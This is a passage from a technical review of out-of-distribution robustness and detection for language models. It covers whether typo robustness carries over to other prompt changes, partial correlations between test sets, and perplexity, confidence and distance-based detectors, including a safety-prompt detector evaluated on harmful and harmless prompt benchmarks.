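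The choice of ordinary test set also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images. With ImageNet as the only ordinary test set, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points. Predicting shifted accuracy from both ImageNet and LAION test images removed this advantage. The LAION models had scored lower on ImageNet because it was not ordinary data for them, and this made their shifted accuracy look surprisingly good.

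### From images to text

Researchers can also apply the correction for ordinary accuracy to text, by calculating partial correlations between test sets. The correction is harder to apply to language models, because the method Shi and colleagues propose requires knowing each model's training data, which are seldom public. The trend may also be less regular, as it was on the altered comments in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark.

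Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on web images, which already include blurry and compressed pictures. Across 58 models, scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on six deliberately strange distortions still varied widely. One large model identified 99.8% of clean images, 88.2% of images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and 24.6% of images with stickers covering parts of the picture. Web text contains typos, so text with artificial typos may likewise not be OOD for language models trained on it.

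The image correlations can't be applied to text. Pixel values vary continuously, so a program can darken a photograph by 1% and change every part of it only slightly. The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, and the model may then receive quite different tokens, as with "youneg". Misspelling a smaller share of the words makes these changes fewer but doesn't make each one smaller.

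Resemblance is also harder to judge in text than in images. Noise and paintings both alter an image's texture, so training on one could plausibly help with the other. The nearest equivalent in text is that typos and archaic words both split into unusual tokens, but new layouts don't have this effect. Two texts can be spelled similarly but have very different tokens, or share most of their tokens but require different knowledge.

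## Does robustness to one kind of text shift predict robustness to another?

Models that withstand one kind of typo well usually withstand similar typos too. Direct comparisons show little sign that resistance to typos carries over to other changes to a prompt, such as extra punctuation or altered answer options.

The idea that robustness carries over can mean that different changes reduce accuracy by about the same amount on average, that the models least affected by one change are also least affected by another, or that a remedy for one change also helps with another. One of these can be true without the others. For example, typos and new layouts might each reduce accuracy by five points on average, even though the models most affected by typos are least affected by new layouts.

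### Robustness as a result of mastering a task

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a model which has mastered a task gives the same answer however the question is presented. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each question in 24 versions, combining two paraphrased templates, two or four worked examples, two levels of randomness in the model's output and three noise settings. These settings added no noise, replaced spaces with another character such as a tab, or put random strings at both ends of the prompt.

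Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 versions. On IMDB, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Every model was more consistent than its random baseline, which assumes that errors on different versions are independent. Under that assumption, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each version would get all 24 right on only 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, of the questions.

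Beating this baseline is not very hard, because errors seldom fall at random. A model that averages 97% accuracy over 24 versions of 100 film reviews makes 72 errors. If all 72 fall on the same three reviews, the model is perfectly consistent, because there are only two possible answers and it gives the wrong one every time. If they fall on 72 different reviews, its consistency is 28%. Beating the baseline shows that some reviews are harder for the model than others, which is true of the questions in almost any test.

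The researchers also concluded that the types of change are largely interchangeable noise. No type explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in whether answers were correct, and about 70% of the statistical tests found no significant effect. But most of the total variance comes from differences between questions, so a small share can still reflect a sizeable effect. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge replies, the 0.5% due to noise corresponds to a gap of at least six percentage points between the best and worst noise settings. The analysis also averages over models, so we can't tell from it whether the models confused by tabs are the ones confused by paraphrases.

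### Easy and hard datasets

The high correlation between accuracy and consistency mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones. Differences between the six datasets account for about 87% of the variation in accuracy, as calculated from the published scores. The correlation is less informative about how two models compare on the same dataset. For example, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

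Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.91, in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. They also list the scores of 14 models on two individual datasets. In those scores, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.98 for questions about Wikipedia tables but −0.1 for questions about financial reports. ToRR counts a model as robust if its score stays the same across versions, even if every answer is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of the financial questions correctly but had the highest robustness score. Without that model, the correlation for the financial questions is 0.6.

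Romanou and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that you can't judge a model's robustness from its average accuracy. They split the variance in a model's right and wrong answers into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. For a model with 50% accuracy, all the variance could be between questions, if it gets half of them right in every version and the other half wrong in every version, or all of it could be between versions, if it gets every question right in half of its versions. Differences between versions made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Some of that may be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once.

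The two findings are compatible because a model can become more consistent as a task gets easier and still be more sensitive to wording than another model with the same accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that preserve meaning. They did not test typos, dialects or new subjects, so their correlation can't show that robustness to typos predicts robustness to dialects or new subjects.

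### How partial correlation works

Models that score higher on one shifted test set usually score higher on another, at least partly because both scores rise with accuracy on the original, unshifted test set. Effective robustness adjusts a single shifted score for that accuracy, while a partial correlation adjusts both scores and then measures whether the remainders are correlated.

Suppose researchers save four copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning. They test each on in-distribution data and on two OOD test sets, A and B. The numbers below are invented.

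| Checkpoint | In-distribution accuracy | A: actual | A: predicted | A: residual | B: actual | B: predicted | B: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 63 | 58 | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 73 | 74 | −1 |

The actual scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.82, so A looks like a good guide to B. To correct for in-distribution accuracy, the researchers fit a line to each test set. For every additional point of in-distribution accuracy, the predicted score rises by 0.5 points on A and by 0.8 on B. They then subtract the predicted score from the actual one:

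e = s_OOD − f(s_ID)

Here s_OOD is a checkpoint's accuracy on the shifted test set, s_ID is its in-distribution accuracy, and f is the fitted line. The difference e, called the residual, shows how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its ordinary accuracy predicts. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two columns of residuals:

ρ = corr(e_A, e_B)

In the example it is −0.67, so when the model does better than expected on A, it tends to do worse than expected on B. The raw correlation was high only because both scores rose during training.

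### Seven test sets for one task

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, applied this method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on small samples from either MNLI or SNLI, two standard datasets. During training, they tested each model on its training dataset and on seven others. They fitted flexible curves instead of straight lines, but this made little difference.

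The partial correlations between test sets showed no stable pattern across models. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and they looked similar whichever dataset the models were trained on.

Even the raw scores show that a single test set can be misleading. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

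| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B generalised well to MNLI but did no better than guessing on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Which model family did better also depended on the test set. Among the models trained on SNLI, every OPT model beat every OLMo2 model on SciTail but lost to every OLMo2 model on PAWS.

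Noise may partly explain the absence of a pattern. The OPT models' scores on WNLI and PAWS stayed between 46% and 53%, and small changes near the level of guessing are largely random, so they would correlate only weakly with scores on another test set. Also, following one model through training shows whether it improves on two test sets at the same time. Finding out whether the best model on one is also the best on the other requires comparing finished models.

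Boglioni and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that one OOD test can substitute for the others, though they studied only one task and two older model families. None of their test sets isolates typos or layout, so the results don't show whether robustness to typos predicts robustness to other shifts.

### Typos compared with other changes to the prompt

Romanou and colleagues tested typos and other changes to the text on the same models and questions. The table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, for each change across six multiple-choice tests given without worked examples. A negative figure is an improvement. A program added the typos, giving each word a 50% chance of being misspelt. The extra spaces are runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, and the quotation marks and line breaks are groups of five at the start and end of the text.

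| Model | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Line breaks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
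| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 3.3 | −3.2 |
| Average | 7.9 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Rank correlation with typos | – | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two rows, calculated from the published results, show that average losses and rankings need separate tests. Typos and quotation marks cause nearly the same average loss, but the models that lose most to one are not reliably the ones that lose most to the other. A study that reported only averages might treat the two changes as equivalent. GPT-5 is among the models most affected by typos and is the least affected by quotation marks. Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest loss from typos and the second-largest from extra spaces. With only eight models, the true correlations could be well above or below these values, but the data do not support using losses from typos to rank models on the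 other changes.

Some of the losses may come from missing answers. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%, far below chance, so many of its replies must have lacked a usable answer, as in the experiments on answer templates. A test with typos could easily miss this weakness.

Leaderboards rank models by accuracy instead of loss, which makes the rankings look more stable. A model far ahead can lose several points and still come first. Even so, a single change to the test altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Without worked examples, the rank correlation between clean and altered tests averaged 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

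The most damaging type of change also depends on the task. When Qwen3 32B wrote computer code, changes to words cut its score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mainly because it copied the broken words into its code, where a stray space inside a variable's name stops the program from running. Adding quotation marks, spaces and line breaks around the prompt lowered the score by only 6.5 points. On grade-school maths, the added characters did more damage, lowering the score by 44.6 points, compared with 14.9 for changes to words. However, its clean maths score of 65% is low for this model, so unreadable answers may have contributed here too.

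Real prompts often contain several irregularities at once. Applying two changes in succession to questions for Qwen3 8B lowered accuracy by as much as 45% for some pairs, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes also affected accuracy. Adding up the losses from each change therefore can't predict how much a messy prompt will lower accuracy.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* provides further evidence that the average loss depends on how the text is changed. Among the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text, swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average and by at most 6.4, while typos lowered them by as much as 26. Removing punctuation made almost no difference.

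The loss from converting requests to lower case was exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models, which suggests that the requests may already have been in lower case. Short requests to a voice assistant may also contain little punctuation to remove. The small losses may therefore reflect the test material more than the models. A change that barely affects any model also can't show which models are robust.

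### Similar changes rank models similarly

*LANTERN* compares three kinds of character noise with changes to the answer options, across 12 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. To add noise, a program altered up to half of the words by adding typing errors, removing a letter or doubling one. To change the answer options, it replaced a wrong option with "All of the above" or a combination such as "Both A and B", so the correct option stayed correct.

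On MMLU, typing errors in half the words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points, and an "All of the above" option lowered it by 13.6. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

The table shows how similarly two changes rank the models by accuracy lost, based on the MMLU results with noise in half the words. The last column is a partial rank correlation that controls for accuracy on clean text, because the more accurate models tended to lose more to typing errors and less to "All of the above".

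| Changes compared | Rank correlation | After correcting for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and missing letters | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Typing errors and doubled letters | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| "All of the above" and "Both A and B" | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Typing errors and "All of the above" | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Typing errors and "Both A and B" | −0.35 | 0.14 |

The models rank in a similar order under changes of the same kind, but their robustness to typing errors is a poor predictor of how they will handle new answer options. Similarly, in image classification, robustness carried over best between corruptions that altered images in similar ways. With 12 models, the weak correlations in the last two rows are compatible with no relationship.

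Individual models had different weaknesses. Llama 3.2 1B lost 5.5 points to typing errors and 40.2 to "All of the above". Its score with that option was 5.9%, and since guessing would give about 25%, it must have chosen the new option on a large share of the questions, a preference that has nothing to do with reading misspelt words. Phi-3.5-mini showed the opposite pattern, with the largest loss from typing errors, 10.6 points, and a loss of only 2.0 from "All of the above".

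These changes alter the content of the options as well as their appearance, so they are not pure format shifts. *LANTERN* also contains at least one result that casts doubt on its set-up. On a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% when a tenth of the words had typing errors. Typos can't plausibly triple a model's score, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

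### Does a remedy for one change help with another?

A remedy for one kind of shift might help with another even if losses and rankings don't carry over. For example, training could teach a model to rely less on the exact form of its input. The most direct evidence so far comes from the small translation models described earlier. Training them on typos sometimes helped with other misspellings but made almost no difference on Reddit posts full of slang.

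Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering reduced the average loss caused by typos, deleted function words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The benefit is small, and because it is averaged over three kinds of change, it may not hold for each one.

They also ran their tests with and without worked examples in the prompt. The results show that one adjustment can have opposite effects on different weaknesses, though the examples were not meant as a remedy. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding examples reduced the loss from typos from 7.1 to 5.9 points but increased the loss from quotation marks from 10.5 to 16.2 points. Its clean accuracy barely changed, so a higher starting accuracy does not explain the increase. For Llama 3.3 70B, both losses fell. A developer who tested only typos would have judged the examples helpful for both models.

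*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests a method designed to make models more robust when they summarise documents. During fine-tuning, the model processes a clean document and an altered one. The method divides each output into segments, matches them by meaning, and penalises differences between matched segments, with extra weight on those that change most. It also limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its original state.

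The three kinds of alteration were synonyms, paraphrases, and typos combined with deleted words. The new method protected least against paraphrases. With BART, a small older model, on news articles, the score for how much the summary's meaning changed was 0.07 for typos, 0.07 for synonyms and 0.45 for paraphrases, compared with 0.64, 0.48 and 0.75 for an earlier robustness method. The new method's score was therefore about 89% lower for typos but only 40% lower for paraphrases.

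The paper reports no experiment that left one type of alteration out of training and then tested the model on it. Its results therefore can't show whether the model became more robust in general or only to the types it trained on. To test whether training on typos helps with paraphrases, researchers would have to leave paraphrases out of training.

Li and colleagues tested a change of domain by training BART on news articles and having it summarise biomedical papers, again with and without alterations. With their method, typos reduced the usual score for overlap with a human-written summary by 0.1% of its value on unaltered text, compared with 1.4% and 9.5% for two earlier methods. Paraphrases reduced it by 6.6%, 13.9% and 11.6% respectively.

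The training therefore still protected against typos when the subject changed. The percentages don't show whether it helped the model with the new subject itself, because each one compares an altered biomedical paper with a clean one. A model could summarise every biomedical paper badly and still show no loss from typos.

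## Do methods that detect corrupted text also detect other shifts?

A detector that reliably flags one kind of unfamiliar text often misses another. In the most direct comparison, a perplexity-based method separated film reviews from reviews of local businesses almost perfectly, but did worse than guessing at detecting text with one misspelt word. Newer detectors built on large models detect changes of domain very well, but researchers have seldom tested the same detector on both typos and other shifts.

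### Confidence, perplexity and distance

Most detectors score a text by a classifier's confidence, by the probability a language model assigns to it, or by the distance between a model's representations of the text and of the reference data.

A confidence detector needs a classifier trained on the reference data. The classifier computes a number z_k for each label k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

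p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The detector's score is the largest of the classifier's label probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, and a low score suggests that the text is OOD. If a film-review classifier's raw outputs are 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is 0.88. The score should fall when a text lacks the features that separate the labels, as a text from a new category might, but a new style or topic need not lower it. The classifier has no option for "neither", so it may confidently label a recipe full of words like "delicious" and "perfect" as a positive review.

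A perplexity detector needs no labels, only a language model, which researchers usually fine-tune on the reference data. For a text of T tokens, the score is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

It should rise with anything that makes the next token harder to predict, including typos, rare words, odd markup and unfamiliar subjects.

For a distance detector, researchers run the text through a model and take its embedding, h(x), from one of the layers. They do the same for the reference texts and calculate the mean embedding μ and the covariance matrix C, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

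d²(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Deviations count for more along directions in which the reference texts vary little. Suppose that embeddings have two independent dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1. A text 3 units from the mean has a squared distance of 9/9 = 1 if it deviates along the first dimension, and 9/1 = 9 if it deviates along the second. If the reference texts have labels, the detector can use the distance to the nearest class mean instead. Any change that moves the embedding away from the reference texts should increase the distance, but which changes do so depends on the model and the layer. The SAE energy score of Suresh and colleagues, which they first tested on typos, also uses a model's internal activations.

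None of these scores requires examples of the shift in advance, but Garg and Beck's early-layer probe was trained to detect corrupted prompts from labelled examples.

### Why high perplexity is ambiguous

The table shows the perplexity calculation for a short sentence, the same sentence with a typo, and a correct but old-fashioned version. The probabilities are invented.

| Version | Probability of each token in turn | Perplexity |
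|---|---|---|
| The young swan swam away | 1/10, 1/100, 1/100, 1/10, 1/10 | 25 |
| The youneg swan swam away | 1/10, 1/1,000 ("you"), 1/10,000 ("neg"), 1/100, 1/10, 1/10 | 100 |
| The youthful swan did glide hence | 1/10, 1/1,000, 1/100, 1/100, 1/100, 1/100 | 100 |

The sentence with the typo and the old-fashioned sentence have the same perplexity, so a detector that uses only perplexity can't distinguish them. The typo concentrates the improbability in two fragments, while the change of style spreads it over most of the sentence, but perplexity averages over all the tokens and so loses this difference.

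Averaging also makes a lone typo hard to detect in a longer text. In a 100-token passage with an ordinary perplexity of 25, the same typo would raise it only to about 27, and ordinary passages differ in perplexity by far more than that.

Looking at tokens one at a time avoids the dilution, but a token with high surprisal doesn't always mean the text is unusual. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. After "The swan's name was", a model might give a thousand names a probability of 1/1,000 each. Any of them would have a surprisal of about 6.9, even though nothing about the sentence is unusual.

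One can correct for this by subtracting the entropy, which is the average surprisal expected under the model's probabilities. In the example with names, the entropy is also 6.9, so the difference is zero. After "Once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 99% and ten other words 0.1% each. The entropy is then only about 0.08, so a word with a surprisal of 6.9 stands out. But that word could be "tine", a typo, or "midnight", as in the first line of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Subtracting entropy therefore removes the false alarms about names but doesn't distinguish typos from poetry.

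### Background shift and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared confidence with perplexity on 14 pairs of datasets, and explained the results by dividing a text's features into two groups. Semantic features, such as "best" in a review, vary with the label, while background features, such as "movie" or "book", don't. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, as are most changes of style and domain. A semantic shift occurs when the test data contains categories absent from training.

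If background features b and semantic features s are independent, and b is also independent of the label y, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. A background shift therefore doesn't change an ideal classifier's confidence. Both kinds of shift change the probability of the text itself, p(x) = p(b) p(s), so irrelevant background differences can hide a small semantic change.

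The researchers fine-tuned two models of similar size on each reference dataset, RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2 as the language model. They also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from labelled examples of both datasets in a pair and so gives a rough idea of how easy they are to tell apart. The table shows AUROC for five of the 14 pairs and, in the last four rows, for tests designed to expose weaknesses in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

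| Reference data | OOD data | Perplexity | Confidence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs, mixed genres (MNLI) | 0.967 | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| News, five categories | News, other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Encyclopaedia, four categories | Encyclopaedia, other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
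| MNLI | One misspelt word | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
| MNLI | "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| MNLI | Sentences built from templates | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| MNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |

Perplexity detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.67, as calculated from the published scores. Confidence was better at detecting both semantic shifts. The pattern also held when the researchers controlled the size of the shift. Appending longer passages of unrelated text to film reviews improved detection by perplexity, while moving more news categories out of the training data improved detection by confidence.

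The low scores for confidence are not always a practical problem. The film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on reviews of businesses (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%), so its confidence had little reason to fall. Failing to flag this shift matters to a user who wants to know when the source has changed, but not to one who only wants a warning of likely errors.

The result for misspelt words is the most relevant to typo studies. Perplexity, which detected most changes of domain well, scored below 0.5 on this background shift, and confidence was only slightly better than guessing. Each example had only one misspelt word. Dilution among the other words would explain a score near 0.5 but not one below it, so the two sets of sentences probably differed in some other way too. The oracle reached 0.984, so the text contained enough information to detect the shift. With so few misspellings,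 the result doesn't show how these methods would perform at a severity of 50%.

Repetition caused the worst failures. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can easily predict the next occurrence, so perplexity falls and the altered text scores as more ordinary than the original. Antonym pairs, in which the second sentence repeats most of the first, have the same effect.

### What changed with larger models

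Distance has since become the strongest simple detector of domain shifts. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured the Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as reference data, this distance detected text from seven other datasets with an AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000. The AUROC for separating long and short film reviews from different sites was 0.996, compared with 0.865 to 0.893 after various kinds of fine-tuning.

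For new categories of news, fine-tuning had the opposite effect, raising the score from 0.550 for the unmodified model to about 0.877 for fine-tuned versions. Uppaal and colleagues explain that pretraining groups embeddings by domain, whereas fine-tuning splits a domain into clusters for its classes. Separate clusters make a new class easier to notice, but texts from other domains can end up in the gaps between them. A developer who chose between the unmodified and fine-tuned models on domain shifts alone would therefore pick the worse detector of new categories.

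*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC without fine-tuning. The OOD texts come from other datasets in the first two columns of results, and are banking requests of a type missing from the reference data in the last two.

| Model size | Film reviews: distance | Film reviews: confidence | Banking: distance | Banking: confidence |
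|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.991 | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.720 |
| 13 billion | 0.992 | 0.939 | 0.905 | 0.739 |
| 30 billion | 0.994 | 0.881 | 0.895 | 0.733 |
| 65 billion | 0.991 | 0.776 | 0.951 | 0.823 |

Distance-based detection outperformed confidence-based detection on both kinds of shift, including the semantic shift on which confidence had outperformed perplexity in 2021. With newsgroup posts as the reference, confidence scored between 0.441 and 0.622, and distance scored at least 0.995. The comparison somewhat favours distance, because nobody had trained these models to choose between the labels.

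Likelihood also worked better when researchers compared two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divided the probability of a text under a general model by its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the reference data. With Llama 2 7B, newsgroup posts as reference data and film reviews as OOD data, AUROC was 0.008 for plain likelihood and 1.000 for the ratio. The first figure is probably so low because each extra token lowers a text's probability, which makes long newsgroup posts look less likely than the single-sentence film reviews. On requests of an unfamiliar type, where lengths are similar, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993 in one dataset and from 0.821 to 0.917 in another.

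This method may be poorly suited to detecting typos. Zhang and colleagues assume that out-of-distribution text is still meaningful human language, so the general model will assign it a fairly high probability. If a typo makes a sentence a thousand times less probable under both models, the ratio of the two probabilities doesn't change. They tested the method on new topics, new types of request, spam and off-topic questions, but not on typos, so this remains a prediction.

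Some benchmarks suggest that results on one dataset help predict results on others. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested many combinations of embedding models and detectors on news, social media and scientific text. The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of detector, and deep networks had no advantage over simple methods such as the distance to the nearest reference texts. The scores were regular enough to predict missing results from a subset of measurements. This helps in choosing a detector, but it requires some measurements on the new dataset, so it can't be used to infer performance on dialect from performance on typos. *TAD-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which no single method did best on every dataset.

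### AP-OOD and Trust The Typical

Distance detectors usually average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, which can hide an anomaly just as averaging surprisal does. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. In ordinary texts, one token's embedding is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, the embeddings are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average close to (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't separate them.

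AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

z̄ = Z softmax(β Zᵀw)

The columns of Z are the token embeddings, w is a direction the method learns from ordinary texts, and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens whose embeddings point in that direction. With β = 0, every token has the same weight. The method learns many directions and, for each one, compares the result for a new text with that for the reference data.

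The researchers tested one model trained to summarise BBC news and another trained to translate English into French. The table shows AUROC for ten of the twelve shifts. The first two methods use embeddings of the input, while perplexity and entropy are computed from the model's output.

| Task | OOD text | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 0.417 | 0.598 |
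| Summary | News from 38 publications | 0.864 | 0.985 | 0.529 | 0.769 |
| Summary | Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.826 | 0.934 |
| Summary | Casual dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.779 | 0.871 |
| Translation | Information technology | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.913 | 0.749 |
| Translation | Subtitles | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.704 |
| Translation | Medical text | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.505 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.718 | 0.860 |
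| Translation | Law | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.451 | 0.534 |
| Translation | 2014 news test | 0.491 | 0.564 | 0.592 | 0.710 |

AP-OOD is much better than the ordinary distance at telling one news publisher from another, and slightly better on most of the other shifts. In translation, perplexity works best on subtitles and entropy works best on the Koran, but no method in the table detects legal text well. Some low scores may be due to the dataset, since the translation model could have been trained on similar text.

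None of these shifts isolates typos. Weighting tokens unequally might help find a single misspelt word, but the experiments don't show whether it does. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD text.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detection to safety. Its method, T3, learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that differs too much from them. T3 computes three embeddings of each prompt and, for each embedding, four measures of its position relative to its nearest neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the region that the harmless prompts occupy. A second model learns which combinations of these measures are normal.

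T3 reached an AUROC of 0.994 on a set of offensive tweets. At a threshold that caught 95% of them, it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model. It also scored above 0.95 on prompts that violate workplace, education and coding policies. On attacks and harmful requests, the same version scored 0.958 on AdvBench but only 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. Many harmful requests are short, plainly worded questions, which may look entirely typical.

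The high scores may partly reflect differences unrelated to harm. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones were always the same kind of instructions T3 was trained on. A detector could separate offensive tweets from instructions by recognising tweets, and the tests included no harmless tweets to rule this out. The same problem affects the tests in other languages, where T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on one benchmark in each of 14 languages. T3 was trained only on English, so the language alone could have raised the score of a harmful Japanese prompt.

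One result counts against this explanation. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 on OR-Bench, which tests whether safety systems wrongly block harmless requests that seem risky. But T3 still flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests at the usual threshold.

### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores and bigger models can't fully solve the problems with out-of-distribution detection. Confidence measures whether a classifier is unsure which known label applies, and distance measures whether the model's internal features for a text or image are unusual. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different source.

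Most of their evidence comes from images. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so both had nearly the same features, and no other formula applied to those features could have recovered the difference.

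Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may miss it. On images, keeping only the most informative feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the OOD images, and the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Directions chosen to detect typos could similarly work poorly for dialect.

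Methods that rely on a classifier's confidence can reject inputs from the training source and accept inputs from elsewhere. Photographs that contain several objects, for example, make a classifier unsure even when they come from the training source. In an experiment on text, researchers trained a model on MNLI to 96.3% accuracy and gave it sentence pairs from SNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the MNLI pairs, confidence-based methods also accepted at least 95% of the SNLI pairs, so they were no better than chance at distinguishing the two datasets.

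The argument also applies to likelihood, because the best possible score is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), and perplexity measures only the denominator. In one of the paper's examples, the reference data are numbers spread around 0 and the OOD data are numbers spread around 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the reference data flags numbers far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the OOD data lie on.

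Li and colleagues found that adding an "anything else" category to a classifier helped it detect OOD inputs only when the examples in that category resembled the OOD inputs in the test. They trained a network to classify images of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. A detector whose only examples of unusual text were typos would have the same limitation.

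### Usefulness for a named purpose

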